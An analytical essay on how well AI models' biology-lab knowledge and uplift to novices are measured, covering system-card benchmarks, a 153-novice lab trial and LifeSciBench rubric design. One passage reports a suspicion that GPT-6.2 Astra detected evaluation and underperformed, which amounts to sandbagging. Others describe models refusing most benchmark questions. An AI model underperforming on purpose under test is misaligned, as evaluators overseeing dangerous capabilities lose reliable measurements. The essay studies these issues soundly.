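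| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October 2026 | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Astra almost certainly has at least as much knowledge of laboratory work as GPT-4o had. It refuses more, as the comparison with GPT-Rosalind-6 shows, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training. The unadjusted scores are therefore nearly useless for tracking the models' knowledge. The adjusted scores are better, but more refusals may account for part of any rise in them. The knowledge of Sol and Luna, which are less capable than Astra, is even harder to judge because OpenAI's table gives a single figure for each.

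OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on tests for High biological capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the results on these tests "regressed slightly" from GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that the model detected it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well, consciously or not.

Outside testers disagree about how much changed. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes mixed changes on SecureBio's biology benchmarks rather than a clear improvement. SecureBio had access to an unreleased variant without biological safeguards, so refusals should have been much less of a problem. But Mowshowitz notes that another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The slight decline in OpenAI's own tests is therefore weak evidence that the model's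 laboratory knowledge has stopped improving.

### What 60 questions and 12 experts can show

Each question in the Gryphon set is worth 1.7 percentage points, and a model's score depends partly on which 60 questions the authors happened to write. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of such questions the model would get right in the long run, and n is the number of questions. For a model exactly at the threshold, p is 0.8. With 60 questions, the standard error is then 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, such a model would score within two standard errors of 80%, or between about 70% and 90%.

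Astra's adjusted score of 90% is at the edge of that range. GPT-Rosalind-6's 85% and GPT-6 Sol's 79.2% are well inside it, so the test can't reliably show whether either model is above or below the threshold, which Sol missed by half a question. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because the experts answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set would have raised their score too.

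TroubleshootingBench has more questions, and its margin of error for Astra is about 8 points either way. The true margin may be wider because each protocol has three questions, and a model that misunderstands the protocol could get all three wrong. Astra's unadjusted score is 12 points above the threshold, so it probably passes anyway.

The threshold on TroubleshootingBench is less certain than the score. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile lies close to the third-best expert's score, so replacing one or two strong people could move it noticeably. If OpenAI picked the 12 at random from a large population of experts, there would be a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that all of them fell below the population's 80th percentile. The range from the sixth-best score to the best would contain that percentile about 91% of the time. Even the range from the worst score to the best would contain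 it only 93% of the time, so a 95% interval would require an assumption about how experts' scores are distributed.

OpenAI's card gives the threshold but not the 12 individual scores. If experts' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the threshold would be about 4 points, and the true 80th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 45%. Astra's 48.44% would still be above that range. GPT-6 Luna's 38.6% is officially a pass but could easily be a fail with a different group of experts.

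Test settings can also change scores by a few points. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on a different SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the comparison models had not.

None of this makes OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High unreasonable. The company calls its thresholds indicative and considers several tests together, and on the virology test alone Astra scored 25 points above the threshold before any adjustment. But a pass or fail on a single test means very little when the score is within a few points of the threshold.

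### Why Astra fails on published protocols

Astra passes TroubleshootingBench but fails ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which ought to be the easiest of these tests for a language model. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses well-known published protocols, which models have probably seen in training, and its errors are egregious. TroubleshootingBench uses private protocols and subtler errors.

Astra's unadjusted score is 12 points above the threshold on TroubleshootingBench and 13 points below it on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Most of that 25-point difference comes from the threshold itself, which is the human experts' 80th percentile. It is 54% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a difference of 18 points. The difference between Astra's own scores accounts for the other 7 points.

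It makes sense that experts would do better with published protocols, since many of them will have used the same protocol or a similar one and will quickly spot a gross error. Their experience helps less with another laboratory's private version of a procedure, particularly one from a different branch of biology. A model is trained on text from all of these branches, so its performance should suffer less when the procedure is unfamiliar. On this view, Astra passes TroubleshootingBench partly because the experts are working outside their specialties.

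It is still unclear why Astra scores only 41% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Refusals explain just 4 points. Some questions may have become ambiguous when OpenAI removed the answer options, so that several fixes are reasonable but only one is marked correct. That might also explain why GPT-6 Sol does slightly better than Astra, at 44.4%. But ambiguity can't fully explain Astra's score, because the best experts scored 54% or more on the same questions. Chance may have contributed too, since the margin of error with 108 questions is about 9 points and Astra's adjusted score is 8.6 points below the threshold.

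These results suggest that a question isn't especially hard for a model just because its source is unpublished. Astra may be able to use general biology and chemistry to work out how a given mistake would affect a protocol it has never seen. That is useful to a novice, but it differs from knowing what the protocol's author learned through practice. I would not conclude from these results that Astra is better at tacit knowledge than at textbook knowledge.

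### How tacit the questions are

Someone has written down an answer to every question in these tests, usually in a sentence or less, so the tests mostly measure what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. OpenAI describes the Gryphon set's tacit-knowledge questions as ones whose answers one gets by finding the right authors or knowing the right people, which is almost a definition of relational tacit knowledge. The troubleshooting questions are about lessons people learn by doing, but many such lessons are easy to state once somebody has noticed them, like the extra 30 seconds in Charlie Low's RNA extraction.

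These questions mostly can't test somatic skill. A model can recognise a badly homogenised sample from a description and recommend a better technique, but that doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out. Like the script concordance test, the questions also leave much of the skill of noticing untested. At the bench, the important detail may be one a novice wouldn't think to mention. Multiple-choice questions make the task easier still, since the right cause is always among the options.

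OpenAI may have become more careful with the word "tacit". Its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-Rosalind-6, uses "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" for TroubleshootingBench but lists a separate multiple-choice test as "Biorisk knowledge". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also uses the heading "Biorisk knowledge". The test appears to be the Gryphon set under a new and probably more accurate name, because Infobae describes a test of biological-risk knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific and gives the same score for Astra as the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card does.

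Even so, relational knowledge could matter a great deal to someone trying to make a weapon. Some of the laser builders succeeded after a telephone call, which can convey only what people can put into words. If a model can give the same help as the person they called, OpenAI has good reason to worry, whether or not the knowledge is tacit in the deeper sense. But the laser builders were trained physicists who already had the manual skills and knew what to ask.

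### Tests near the end of their use

OpenAI thinks both of its tests may no longer be informative. It writes in the Astra card that the Gryphon set could be saturated, that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, and that it is considering retiring both. It had raised this possibility two months earlier in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The case for retiring the Gryphon set is strong. Astra's adjusted score is only six questions short of perfect, and a few of those questions may have faulty or disputable answers. Refusals account for so many of the remaining differences between models that the test now measures caution about as much as knowledge.

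TroubleshootingBench is less obviously saturated, since Astra gets more than half of the questions wrong before adjustment. However, a test can saturate well below 100%. OpenAI believes this is happening on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 and the much older GPT-5 scored 57.7. If many failures in TroubleshootingBench have more than one plausible cause, its practical maximum could also be well below 100%. But GPT-6 Luna and Astra score 10 points apart, which suggests that the test can still separate weaker models from stronger ones. It no longer affects OpenAI's decisions very much, because even Luna is above the threshold.

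New questions of the same kind would be expensive, because one group of experts has to write them, another has to review them and a third has to set the threshold. For the Critical level, OpenAI has begun replacing its older tests, including a protein-binding test it found to be flawed, with tests in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments. These have more reliable answer keys, but they measure skill at biological design, not troubleshooting. If OpenAI retires both of its own High-level tests without replacing them, it will be left with SecureBio's virology test, which Astra passes easily, and ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which Astra fails.

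## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's troubleshooting tests measure a model's knowledge of failed experiments, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge at the bench. The direct way to find out is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Here, that means putting beginners in a laboratory, giving some of them a model and seeing whose experiments work.

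Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial yet in a biology laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of METR's researchers helped to run the trial.

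### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks, while firewalls blocked AI tools. The 77 people in the AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so refusals should have mattered much less than they do in OpenAI's scores. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in.

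The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial does not cause disease.

Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. They could not ask another person for help. The team blocked email and chat, and let them read online forums but not post. They were therefore much like the laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, and the trial in effect tested whether a model could replace the kind of help a laboratory could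 get by telephoning someone who had a working laser.

The trial assessed participants by their physical results instead of an answer key. Instruments measured what each participant had made, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the coded samples and mixed those from different groups together. The participants knew whether they had a model.

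The team also pre-registered the trial, recording before the work began that the main outcome would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The team registered the detailed analysis plan later and lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had finished, but both times nobody analysing the data yet knew who was in which group. The lower mark made success easier for everyone and could not have been chosen to favour one group.

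### Small differences, mostly in the models' favour

Models made no clear difference to the main outcome. Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence, and four in the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
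| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but only the difference in cell culture comes close to statistical significance (one-sided P = 0.059). If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and one at least this large in either direction roughly 10% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. I think the models probably did help with cell culture, although the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would show a good result by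 chance.

Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each one. The AI group was ahead at all but the final step of cloning. Active Site divides the work differently in its summary and gets 16 out of 17. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task tends to persist, and leading at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached, and it gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

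The team then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at a task using the internet alone, the best guess is that 28% would succeed with access to AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The team had not planned this analysis and added it because so few people had completed the tasks.

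### What nine completions can settle

The team chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did. With numbers this small, one more completion in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices can do this work with the internet alone, the result is compatible with anything from about 1.6% to 17% doing it with a model. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group to raise that chance to 90%.

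The result surprised many experts, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Before the results were known, subject specialists and people with good forecasting records had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the work without models and 27% with them. Both figures were far too high, but they imply a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the interval for that ratio. The trial does count against a big absolute gain. The experts predicted a gain of 15 percentage points, while a rough interval around the actual difference runs from about 9 points worse to 6 points better. So in mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to do this work in eight weeks. They could still have doubled the small number who managed it, which might matter to someone worried about rare misuse.

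Completing the sequence would not have shown that a person could make a virus at home either, because the team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next.

### Showing and telling

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group had spent more time with models than with any one website. Its members became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

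Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. A video can also show details its maker never thought to mention, like the metal frame that visitors copied from working laser laboratories. A model's written answer contains only what someone has put into words, or what the model can infer from it.

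The survey supports only limited conclusions. It compared one enormous website with several competing models, so people who found AI helpful may have split their votes among the models. Viewers also can't learn from a video that they are holding the pipette wrongly. A model could in principle point this out from a photograph, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

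YouTube's popularity helps to explain why the two groups ended up so close, since both had access to it. The trial measured what models add for someone who can already watch experts at work, and if videos supply much of what a beginner needs, a model can add less.

### The same generation of models on paper

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on written questions. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. On SecureBio's virology test, novices with only the internet scored 0.051, far below the experts' average of about 0.22, while novices with models scored 0.277.

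The participants could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Active Site's laboratory, so better models can't explain why AI helped novices more on paper than in the laboratory. Access to AI multiplied novices' scores on paper by more than five, but in cell culture, the laboratory work where it helped most clearly, it multiplied the success rate by 1.25.

The written study also has weaknesses. Only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the virology questions and other short questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

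It also found that novices using models usually did worse than the models alone, which bears on the laboratory results. On a molecular biology test, for example, the novices scored 0.253 and a model by itself scored 0.492. Some of the correct information the models could provide was not reaching the novices' answers, even on tests that involved no laboratory work.

The other finding comes from a long virology design problem, the one set of tasks where AI did not help (0.534 with it, 0.582 without). The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. Refusals and a mistake in the instructions make the result hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, a good part of the uplift on written tasks came from locating knowledge that was already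 written down, which is the easiest part of relational tacit knowledge for a model to replace. Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question how their results carry over to a physical laboratory.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues point out that written tests don't capture somatic tacit knowledge, and Epoch AI, a research group, had made a similar criticism of AI developers' biology tests. But a lack of this physical skill may not fully explain the novices' results, because a later look at the trial's records suggests that much of the advice they received was bad.

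Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, focused on the choice of which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which participants had to make before any bench work. This choice requires no manual skill, because a person or a program can work it out by reading the sequences.

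The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Many of them had in fact ordered several pieces, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last attempt, the 77 members of the AI group divide up like this:

| What happened in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
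| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, only 17 had a plan that could have worked. Among everyone with a workable plan, 12 out of 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, which is probably right, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of those with the wrong plan would have failed even with the right one.

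Much of the problem with the wrong plans came from the models. Hong and colleagues found that they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI group submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but got it right at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

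An expert might have caught these errors or asked a better question. METR stresses that a trial like this measures a model and its user together. Participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Heavier users did no better at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone wouldn't have helped. But people who are stuck also ask more questions, so we can't tell from this comparison what skilled use would have achieved.

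Lack of manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than many people had assumed, at least for the simpler tasks. About 80% of participants passed the micropipetting test. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the assumption that people have to learn it from a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue similarly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people who call tacit knowledge a barrier are lumping together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

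These estimates come from the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years in laboratories, not from measurements. If they are roughly right, eight weeks of half-days was long enough to learn to use a pipette but short for everything else. RNA quantification, where success rates were 10% or less, only became available in the 23rd of the 39 sessions. Lack of time may therefore explain many of the failures in both groups. It explains less well why the groups performed so similarly, unless the models' advantage would have appeared only later.

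For cloning, bad plans seem to have stopped more people than bad technique did. It is unclear from the records that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed whether the same was true of virus production, where more than 80% of both groups failed and technique may have mattered more.

### What newer models would change

All the models in the trial date from mid-2025 or earlier. The newest, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended. Models have since become much better at written tests. By May 2026, the latest ones scored between 55% and 61% on SecureBio's virology test when working alone, according to Hindustan Times.

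Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both changes should help novices in particular. If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This figure is optimistic, for the reasons given above, but it shows how much the outcome could depend on the choice of plan.

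Newer models still make serious errors in harder versions of this work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can write complete cloning designs and protocols. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, passed 27.0% of the protocol-development tasks and failed 14 of the 50 in all ten attempts. Its failures often came from misunderstanding the purpose of a step, which led it to leave out a control, for example, and seldom from a lack of basic knowledge. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that current models are convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them.

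These findings are compatible because choosing the right pieces of DNA is only one of many decisions in a complete design. A model that got each of ten independent decisions right 88% of the time would produce a flawless design only 28% of the time. However, some designs that fail this test might work in the lab, because an experiment without a proper control can still yield the right product.

Only another trial would show how much novices' results improve with better advice, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as future work. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial occupied a team of four for over a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set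 of biology questions. Developers also often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

METR proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, and using written tests for the releases in between. This seems sensible to me. A series of trials could show how many novices would succeed at a given test score, which written tests alone can't, provided that the relationship between scores and success stays reasonably stable. The trials would also have to include more than novices, because Active Site's trial didn't measure how much a model helps a trained biologist, who is better placed to notice its mistakes.

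A cheaper kind of physical test doesn't involve beginners. OpenAI chose a standard reaction for joining DNA, partly because the result is easy to measure, and tested whether a model could improve the reaction. Tests like this check whether a model's ideas work in the lab, but not whether an untrained person could follow its instructions.

### Recording work at the bench

Active Site's assessors could measure what each person had made, and the notebooks recorded what people thought they had done. Neither the measurements nor the notebooks show what people's hands were doing when an experiment went wrong. Transfyr, the start-up that caught Charlie Low's late timer, is trying to record those hand movements.

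Scientists in the company's laboratory wear small cameras on headbands and describe their work into microphones, The New York Times reports. Three more cameras film each bench from above. The company also collects data from the equipment and tracks supplies down to the batch number of the gloves, in case fumes from a glove affect an experiment. AI models identify the objects in the video and write a description of every few seconds of work.

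The journal JoVE has published videos of experiments since 2006, but its authors decide what to film and explain, so they can leave out details they don't know are important. Transfyr records everything and looks for the important differences afterwards. According to its co-founder Anna Marie Wagner, even well-trained scientists vary enormously in how they do the same experiment, and a protocol that takes one researcher six hours may take another eight.

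Recordings like these could allow better tests. A tester could show a model a video of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, without first describing the symptoms. That would test whether the model notices the important detail, which written questions mostly give away. In an uplift trial, researchers could use recordings to tell participants who followed bad advice correctly from those who made mistakes carrying out good advice. Recordings might also let a model coach novices as they work. Hong and colleagues suggest that one way to do this is with augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the user sees.

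The approach is mostly unproven so far. Transfyr emerged in August 2026 with $25 million in initial funding, and Low's timer is one good anecdote. Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, likes the approach but wants detailed evidence that it improves science. He suggests tracking half of the experiments at 50 laboratories and comparing progress. Cameras also miss some of what a skilled person relies on, such as how hard they are pressing.

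Collins is optimistic about recording in molecular biology because the field is mature and its scientists largely agree on the fundamentals. He expects it to reveal much less in fields where scientists still disagree about which experiments would yield important information. A recording can show that two people worked differently, but someone still has to know which of them got the right result.

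## Breaking expertise into written criteria: LifeSciBench

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and much expert work has no physical result to check. A more direct approach is to ask experts to list, for each task, everything they would look for in a good answer. OpenAI did this for LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks in biology and drug development that it announced in June 2026.

### How OpenAI built the test

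To build LifeSciBench, Liu, Ho and colleagues first asked working scientists what they do most often. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of work, including data analysis, experimental design and "translation", which means judging what a laboratory result implies for patients. Then 173 scientists wrote the tasks. All had PhDs and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

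Each task has a request, phrased as a scientist might put it to a colleague, and a rubric. Just over half of the tasks also come with files, such as microscope images or DNA sequences. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, each worth a certain number of points. Under the guidelines, authors were to limit each criterion to one thing and word it so that a grader could judge it from the answer alone.

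Accepted tasks went through an average of six rounds of automated review and at least two rounds of expert review. Each task needed either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of experts in the field. A separate group of 453 reviewers, who had written none of the tasks, then rated them and agreed 98.3% of the time that they were realistic.

These rules make grading more consistent, but a case is unlikely to pass review if good scientists disagree about it, or agree but cannot say why. Review therefore probably excludes much of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

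The models get one attempt at each task. They can search the web but can't ask the scientist what she meant. An automated grader then checks the answer against each criterion separately.

### Scores and passes

The score for one task is:

score = points for criteria the answer meets ÷ total points available

The normalised score is the average of this figure over all the tasks. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model earns at least 70% of the points. Two models can have the same normalised score but very different pass rates. A model that earned 60% of the points on every task would have a normalised score of 0.60 and a pass rate of zero. A model that earned 100% on half the tasks and 20% on the rest would have the same normalised score but a pass rate of 50%. The second model would be more useful to a scientist who could tell which tasks it had done well.

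Liu and colleagues tested five models:

| Model | Normalised score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's biology model. The version tested here is earlier than the one whose laboratory scores helped to interpret Astra's. Its lead on LifeSciBench warrants some caution because OpenAI designed the benchmark partly to measure and improve GPT-Rosalind.

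In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported newer scores of 60.3% for Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not specify which of the two measures it used. They are probably normalised scores, because a pass rate of 60% would mean that OpenAI's general models had more than doubled their pass rate within a month of the first results. OpenAI also calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the questions may have changed. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable models because they refused to answer most of the questions.

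On either measure, Astra barely improved on Sol, although the score on another science benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Astra may be no better at this kind of work, refusals may have lowered its score, or the rubrics may include items that even a very good answer would leave out. Liu and colleagues describe the test as far from saturated, partly because there are 171 tasks that no model passed. But they report no expert baseline, so nobody can tell how many of those tasks a good scientist would pass.

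OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of the translation tasks, which call for a lot of judgement, but only 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers and 24.0% of those that required an exact sequence or structure. This is surprising if one thinks of judgement as the hard part of science, though OpenAI accepts that stricter grading may explain some of the gap. A long, well-informed discussion of a drug's prospects will meet many criteria, whereas a wrong number gets no credit however well the model writes about it.

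### A task about an Alzheimer's drug

OpenAI has published six of the tasks with their criteria. One concerns PILRA, a protein found on immune cells. People with one variant of it seem to be partly protected from Alzheimer's disease, so an antibody that blocks the protein might work as a treatment. The antibody doesn't recognise the mouse version of PILRA, so researchers put human microglia (the brain's immune cells) into mice that lacked a normal immune system and were prone to Alzheimer's-like plaques. The antibody drew the human cells towards the plaques and reduced inflammation, as did deleting the PILRA gene.

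The task asks whether this is enough proof of concept in a living animal to support developing the antibody. It also asks for an assessment of how strong the evidence is and of the model's main limitations. The full rubric, in simpler words, is:

| What the answer should say about the mouse experiment | Points |
|---|---|
| Mice without normal immunity can't show what immune cells outside the brain do | 5 |
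| It doesn't fully reproduce the inflammation seen in Alzheimer's | 5 |
| It is biased towards the antibody's effects on microglia | 9 |
| It is a poor model of how neurons and microglia work together | 8 |
| It ignores PILRA's role in restraining inflammation outside the brain | 9 |
| It misses how PILRA holds back several other types of immune cell | 4 |
| It misses PILRA's indirect effect on T cells | 4 |
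| It can't show whether any dose is both safe and effective | 9 |
| It can't show how much antibody would get stuck outside the brain | 9 |
| It misses that PILRA may have opposite effects inside and outside the brain | 5 |
| It is not sufficient proof of concept | 5 |
| **Total** | **72** |

Some of these are things people learn from working on drugs. A biologist who had never developed an antibody might not consider that it could bind to cells in the blood and never reach the brain. By writing this down, the task's author turned relational tacit knowledge into something a grader can check.

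But a good scientist would probably notice several things that the criteria leave out. People with the protective variant have had it all their lives, while patients would start treatment in old age, perhaps after much of the damage was done. The variant also reduces binding by only about half, whereas deleting the gene removes the protein altogether, so the two don't necessarily support the same dose. Neither reported benefit shows that the mice remembered anything better. A scientist might also suggest a next experiment.

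The rubric's biggest omission is the strength of the evidence, which the task asks about. The case for the antibody is quite good in some ways, since human genetics, cell experiments and the mouse study all support it. But an answer earns none of the 72 points for saying so, so one that weighed both sides carefully would score no better than a plain list of objections.

### Earning points by writing more

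Anyone graded on a list of criteria has an incentive to mention everything. Every criterion shown in the six published tasks only adds points, so an irrelevant paragraph doesn't lower the score and may raise it by happening to meet a criterion.

One of these tasks gives the model data from a cervical cancer and asks it to recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric awards points for identifying five possible targets, so a model that followed the instructions strictly and discussed only two would miss points that a model discussing all five would earn. Reviewers were supposed to check that the question asked for everything the rubric rewarded.

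OpenAI corrects for length on its health tests, which also use rubrics. HealthBench Professional, the version for questions from clinicians, makes no adjustment for an average answer of 2,000 characters. Above that, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives Sol an unadjusted score of 64.1 with an average answer of 3,228 characters. The calculation is:

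1. 3,228 − 2,000 = 1,228 characters over the limit.
2. 1,228 ÷ 500 = 2.456 blocks of 500 characters.
3. 2.456 × 1.47 = 3.6 points to subtract.
4. 64.1 − 3.6 = 60.5.

The length correction makes little difference when two models write answers of similar length. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 68.2 before the correction and 64.7 after it, with a lead over Sol of about four points either way. But on the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters, the correction can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest answers of the eight models in the GPT-5.6 card, averaging 4,222 characters. It had the highest score before the correction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

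The right size for the penalty is debatable. Some long answers are better because they include a warning the doctor needed, and a flat rate penalises them as heavily as padded ones. The rate also differs a lot between versions of the test. On HealthBench Consensus, where recent models score around 95 and have little room to improve, it is only 0.20 points. Still, a rough correction is better than none, and Liu and colleagues don't report one for LifeSciBench. They say the test measures whether a model understands how much detail to give, but it is hard to see how it could if extra detail is never penalised.

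### One fatal error

Adding up points also assumes that the value of meeting one criterion doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, but in expert work a single mistake can make everything else worthless.

In another published task, the model has to plan how to join three pieces of DNA in order by Golden Gate cloning, in which an enzyme gives each piece short ends that fit the next one. The plan must include six primers, the short strands that determine those ends. The crucial end of each primer is worth 6 of the rubric's 100 points, so a model that got one of them wrong and everything else right would score 94% and pass comfortably. But one of the pieces would probably not join to its neighbour, and a scientist who followed the plan would have wasted the primer order and a few days' work. Wrong plans of this general kind stopped many of the novices in Active Site's trial.

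The Alzheimer's task has the same weakness, since its final verdict is worth only 5 of the 72 points. An answer that listed every limitation but concluded that the evidence was good enough would get 67 points, or 93%. An answer that reached the right verdict and explained only the five limitations worth the most points would get 49 points, or 68%, and fail. Most drug developers would surely prefer the second answer.

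The second answer also concentrates more on what matters most. This rubric gives important points more weight, but the grader gives the same credit whether the answer opens with the decisive objection or leaves it until the ninth paragraph. Efficient experts lose marks on medical checklists for much the same reason.

Test designers could fix some of this by making certain criteria compulsory, so that an answer with the wrong verdict or a useless primer fails automatically, and by deducting points for serious errors. But they would have to foresee the fatal errors, and a model can make mistakes that no human expert would think of. Emphasis is harder to reduce to criteria, which is one reason to ask experts to compare whole answers instead.

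The pass rate prevents a model from getting a respectable result with half-finished answers. GPT-Rosalind, for example, earned at least half of the points on 109 tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time. But a 70% threshold can't distinguish an answer that lacks some minor details from one that lacks the only detail that matters.

### How well automated graders match experts

Having scientists check 19,020 criteria for every new model would be too expensive, so the results depend on an automated grader. Liu and colleagues also had experts grade a sample of the answers and say they compared the two sets of grades, but they give no figures for how closely the grades matched and don't name the model that did the grading.

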